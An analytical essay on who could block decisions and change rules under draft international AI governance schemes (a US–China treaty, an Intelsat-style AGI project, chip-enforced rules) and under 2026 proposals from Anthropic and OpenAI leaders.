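Researchers have nevertheless drafted rules for bodies that would have such authority. Three drafts are detailed enough to work out who could block a decision, what would happen if members could not agree, and how members could change the rules. The drafts cover a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, an international project to build very advanced AI, and a system that enforces rules inside AI chips. No government has adopted any of them.

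### A treaty led by the United States and China

*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty to stop anyone from building it until developers can do so safely, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers the risk of human extinction too high to continue. Their draft sorts training runs by size:

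| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology |

For scale, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. The ban starts slightly below the amount of computation developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025.

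Under one draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would run the treaty from day to day, and each council member could veto that body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty, and the council could invite some to its debates, but they would have no vote.

For runs in the middle band, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the training site and give written approval. If either side refuses, the training cannot start. The rule applies worldwide, so a French company would need American and Chinese approval, while France would have no say over runs in either country.

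If each side's inspectors were independently wrong 20% of the time, this rule requiring both sides' approval would pass 4% of unsafe runs and block 36% of safe ones. Deliberate refusals are probably a bigger problem than honest mistakes, because either government could use its inspectors to hold back the other's companies. Each government would need the other's approval for its own runs, which should discourage such refusals, but less so if one country has much more training to lose.

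Once training has begun, a veto can let a run continue rather than block it. If monitoring shows worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the government whose own company is training the model could cancel the pause. The drafters could prevent this by exempting pause orders from the veto, or by requiring both countries to approve the run again at set points.

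The same veto applies when the technical body wants to change a compute threshold, and deadlock leaves the old one in force even as developers learn to do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the two countries would have to agree to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft also bans research that makes training more efficient, partly for this reason. If that ban failed, a country that wanted looser limits could get them by vetoing every update.

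The director-general of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Because one member's objection blocks approval, a developer could wait for an emergency limit to expire. Keeping the limit in force until both countries voted to lift it would solve that problem, but it would also let one official impose a lasting rule with the support of a single government.

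The director-general's appointment also needs consensus. The term is four years, renewable once, and Article III does not provide for an acting head. If the two countries could not agree on a successor, nobody could use the emergency power.

Article III also has the council approve *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors visit a site that another country finds suspicious. Without an exception to the consensus rule, the suspected country could block its own inspection, which is the kind of protection for violators that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies partly on each country's own intelligence agencies and forbids parties from interfering with satellite and other remote monitoring.

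The technical body would also have to approve every transfer of AI chips. China and the United States could each use the veto to block the other's shipments to its allies. The US government now restricts chip exports without needing anyone's approval, so it would give up a good deal of control.

The council can add members, a choice Scher and colleagues leave to negotiation. They want to keep the council small because each additional veto makes the rules harder to update. A new member would gain a veto over the limits but not over individual runs, since Article IV names only American and Chinese inspectors. Later members would have less power than the United States and China unless those two agreed to share their veto over runs.

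### Intelsat and a threshold that fell over time

The research organisation Forethought has proposed that allied governments build advanced AI together, under voting rules taken from Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements.

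Votes depended on each country's use of the system, estimated at first from its international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and a limit on new members' votes guaranteed it would keep at least 50.5%, so it could block any decision. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree.

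For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply enough votes without European support. Acting alone, the European countries could therefore delay such a decision for two months but not block it. Members still took most decisions unanimously, as one would expect if everyone knew how a vote would turn out.

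A falling threshold could help an AI body overcome deadlock, but its effect would depend on what the members were voting on. If the threshold for approving a model's deployment fell after 60 days, supporters of release could wait for it to fall, whereas a falling threshold for ordering a pause would make waiting favour caution. An AI body that copied Intelsat's rule would probably want to apply it only to restrictions.

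Intelsat's dominant member, the United States, also gave up its majority. The interim agreements committed members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. The United States had expected its technological lead to shrink, and had accepted less influence later in return for a quick agreement and control over early choices. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

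### Weighted votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought describes the proposal as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated according to shares in the project.

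| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, which agree not to train frontier models without permission | 10% | Not stated |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

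The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves some important decisions off its list of major decisions. Members need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, and the project can change that threshold. Neither decision is on the list, so the United States could apparently approve its own companies' runs and reset the threshold by itself. Starting a new training run inside the project is not on the list either, although the project would have to follow a safety policy adopted by two-thirds of the votes.

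### How much power the founders would have

The United States can block any major decision because everyone else together holds only 48% of the equity. Any four of the other founders could also block one, since six of the nine must agree. The UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do this together, as could the four founders that Forethought includes for their role in making chips.

The *Shapley-Shubik index* measures this kind of power. If members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, the member whose arrival first gives the proposal enough support to pass is *pivotal*. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal, so the members' scores add up to 1.

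Suppose that only the founder test matters, except that the United States must be among the six. If the United States is one of the first five founders to join, the sixth founder to join is pivotal. If it joins sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth, the United States is pivotal, because at least five other founders have already joined. It therefore scores 4/9, or 44%. The other eight founders share the remaining 5/9 equally, so each scores 5/72, or about 7%. On ordinary decisions, the United States scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

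The index treats every order as equally likely, but alliances make some orders more likely than others. The score would overstate the influence of a founder that almost always follows the United States and understate the influence of one with many allies among the founders.

The two-thirds test on votes could change these scores greatly. If all equity counts towards the total, the nine founders together hold 67%, just over the 66.7% needed. The eight smaller founders would have about 1.9% each if they split their 15% equally, so without votes from outside the founding group, any one founder's refusal would block deployment. Each founder would then score 1/9, giving New Zealand the same score as the United States.

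However, the appendix is unclear about which equity counts in votes. It denies votes to companies but does not specify whether their shares still count toward the total. It also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the 10% reserved for countries in good standing may carry no votes unless those countries join. The next table shows how much these ambiguities matter.

| Equity included in the total | American share of the total | Additional equity the United States needs for two-thirds |
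|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10 reserved points | 58% | 8 points |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 78% | None |

In the last case, the founder test would be the only limit on the United States. But the appendix leaves that test out and requires only two-thirds of the votes, even for amendments to the treaty. The United States could deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty without any other country's support. This could well be true at first, because outsiders would buy their shares in stages. The United States would lose this power only when other countries held more than 11 points of voting equity on top of the founders' 67. A real treaty would have to include the founder test and define the total.

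Forethought adds physical controls that divide power more evenly than the votes do. The project would encrypt each model's weights and distribute the parts among the founders, and at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. The United States would count as only one founder. Every founding country's leader would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each could use a switch alone, every founder could veto running the models, regardless of the vote. That would protect the smaller founders against an American takeover, but it would also give any one of them a way to extract concessions.

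If members cannot agree on deployment, the model stays unreleased. This default protects the public from an unsafe release, but not from dangers during training and testing. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act before training, because controlling a dangerous model that already exists requires more invasive measures.

The treaty would be interim, and members would have to make permanent rules by 2045, or within five years of developing AGI if that came sooner. The draft does not specify what would apply if they failed to agree. A country that had pulled far ahead by then would have little reason to accept a smaller share, so the smaller founders would do better to agree on a default before joining.

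### Rules that chips enforce

Both designs so far depend on governments carrying out what a body decides. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine AI chips that would enforce the rules themselves. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant security processor, which could, for instance, refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Their basic system works as follows:

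1. A small group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, each hold a secret key for signing updates to the rules.
2. A chip accepts an update only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each update expires after a fixed period, such as three months.
4. If no valid update replaces it, the chip locks down.
5. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

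Requiring unanimity for updates prevents anyone from rewriting the rules to harm any one approver, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks set the limit on how strict the rules can become.

Expiry dates keep every chip up to date, but they also shift bargaining power. In the earlier four-state example, State 20 accepted rules up to 40 because expiry would have removed all limits. If expiry instead locked every chip, an outcome counted as 100, State 80 would refuse anything looser than 60 because it would prefer a lockdown. The approver that minds a lockdown least therefore has the strongest position.

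Aarne and Petrie describe the result as a *hostage problem*. An approver could demand concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips lock. The threat would be especially strong from a state that had secretly found a way to bypass the controls on its own chips. Majority extension is meant to prevent this, but how well it works depends on the number of approvers:

| Approvers | Signatures needed to change the rules | Signatures needed to extend them | Smallest group that can cause a lockdown |
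|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States and China were the only approvers, a majority would require both, so either could still use its veto as leverage. With three approvers, two could threaten the third.

Letting any single approver extend the rules would remove the hostage problem, but an approver could then sign a stricter update in public, secretly extend the old rules as well, and keep using them in some of its data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a state might claim that some of its chips had gone missing. Another possible remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting updates, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

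Aarne and Petrie also consider a *k*-of-*n* rule in which some states may have more votes than others. They say that blocking an update takes *n* − *k* votes, but it takes *n* − *k* + 1.

Each major state would probably insist on enough votes to block an update alone, since a majority could otherwise write rules that slowed the chips one country mainly uses. With 100 votes, giving five states a blocking share each requires a threshold of at least 81. At 81, each of the five needs 20 votes, which leaves none for anybody else. At 85, each needs 16, which leaves 20 for the rest of the world. A *k*-of-*n* rule that satisfied every major state would therefore differ little from a system of approvers.

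A less drastic default could make losing a vote easier to accept. When the rules expired, a chip could fall back on a *baseline ruleset* that still allowed small computations and the use of models already approved as safe. Hospitals and businesses could keep working while governments argued about research on new models. Aarne and Petrie warn that this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, and that major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

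Enforcement by chips partly solves the compliance problem in Maggi and Morelli's model, because an outvoted state could not ignore the result. It could leave only by making chips without the controls, which would give others time to respond. A more dangerous failure would occur if a state found a flaw in the controls, freed its own chips, and then refused to sign the update that fixed or loosened the controls on everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone might make the system unacceptable to key states. They think an agreement under which chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable, since other states could stop complying as soon as they detected a violation.

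The choice of approvers would be hard to reverse, because manufacturers would build the approvers' keys into each chip. Adding or removing an approver on chips already in use would presumably require all the existing approvers to sign an update, including any being removed.

### Who would decide under the companies' proposals

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of two AI companies published proposals for controlling the pace of AI development. Neither proposal would create an international body, but both raise the question of who may block a powerful model.

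In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes American legislation that includes risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. The plan would also allow training or deployment to be blocked if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

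If an authority has the power to block a developer but cannot reach a decision, the developer may proceed unless the law also requires a positive result first. The plan's waiting period avoids this problem because it would apply without a vote. For 60 to 90 days, a more capable model could not help to build its successors. The period would also end without a vote, so an authority that was still worried on the last day would have to act.

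Congress would have to pass the plan. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses from January but may get a cool response from the White House. The president is a veto player, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. Other countries would have no vote, although Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

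Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would leave no individual approvals to argue over, but later congressional majorities and presidents could repeal it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. He did not propose a procedure for making that decision.

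Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal depends on agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. The proposal names no verifier, penalty or first limit. A company that refused to join would face no restriction, so each developer would in effect have a veto over its own obligations. OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, argues that a company should not lose ground to rivals for being cautious.

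Even if the companies agreed to vote, the voters would be competitors. If four of five developers were behind, they would benefit from deciding that the leader's safeguards were inadequate. The choice of measure matters too. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI also accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgment, so it matters who the judges are.

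Anthropic and OpenAI had already disagreed in June about the power to block deployments. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. An evaluator without the power to block can only inform others, and the company still decides whether to deploy.

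### Objections to the designs

**Great powers would entrench their control.** Scher and colleagues name the United States and China in their treaty, and Forethought's design gives the United States 52% of the equity. Both argue that no other terms are feasible. They may be right, but such privileges can last a long time, as they have in the Security Council. A treaty could instead give inspection rights to any country above a certain share of the world's AI chips, so the countries holding those rights would change as their shares did. An expiry date for the voting rule, as in Intelsat's interim agreements, would also help, provided the old rule did not continue by default.

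**Most of the world would have no vote.** Under the proposed treaty, other countries would accept the limits without any power to change them. Forethought admits that its proposed group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and proposes giving non-members a share of the equity and cheap access to AI instead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. They could then block any new rule, but they would first have to agree on how to cast their shared vote.

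Taiwan's chip factories give it a de facto veto, but China's position complicates its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Both designs would depend on Taiwan's cooperation without giving it a vote.

**The bodies would be too slow.** Whether delay is dangerous depends on what happens in the meantime:

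| Design | No agreement on one model or training run | No agreement on stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty | The run does not start | Old limits stay, and emergency limits lapse after 30 days |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project does not deploy the model | The United States decides ordinary rules, and major ones stay as they are |
| Rules in chips | Current rules apply automatically | A majority extends the current rules, or the chips lock |
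| Amodei's legislation | The model may proceed unless the authority blocks it | The existing law stays |
| OpenAI's proposal | Each company decides | Each company decides |

The objection is strongest against the right-hand column, where old rules can remain in force while AI advances. Shorter expiry periods would make approvers renegotiate the rules more often, but would also give them more chances to withhold approval to extract concessions. Adding approvers would slow each agreement further.

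**The necessary states would refuse to join.** Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty did not exist in 2025, and Trump was still rejecting global limits in November 2026. The treaty would require developers to give inspection teams with foreign staff access to all the code and data for monitored runs. That is hard to reconcile with Chatham House's judgment that China could not accept inspections of confidential models.

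Forethought suggests that allies could pressure the United States by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. The Netherlands and Japan might have to accept serious economic and military risks to make such a threat credible. Forethought thinks they might do so if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence over it. It also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. That argument is weaker if one small founder can block deployment in a vote.

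Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US–China incident channel of September 2026 resembles such a first step. Later stages would be harder, because each country would have to accept that the other could block a training run on its own territory.
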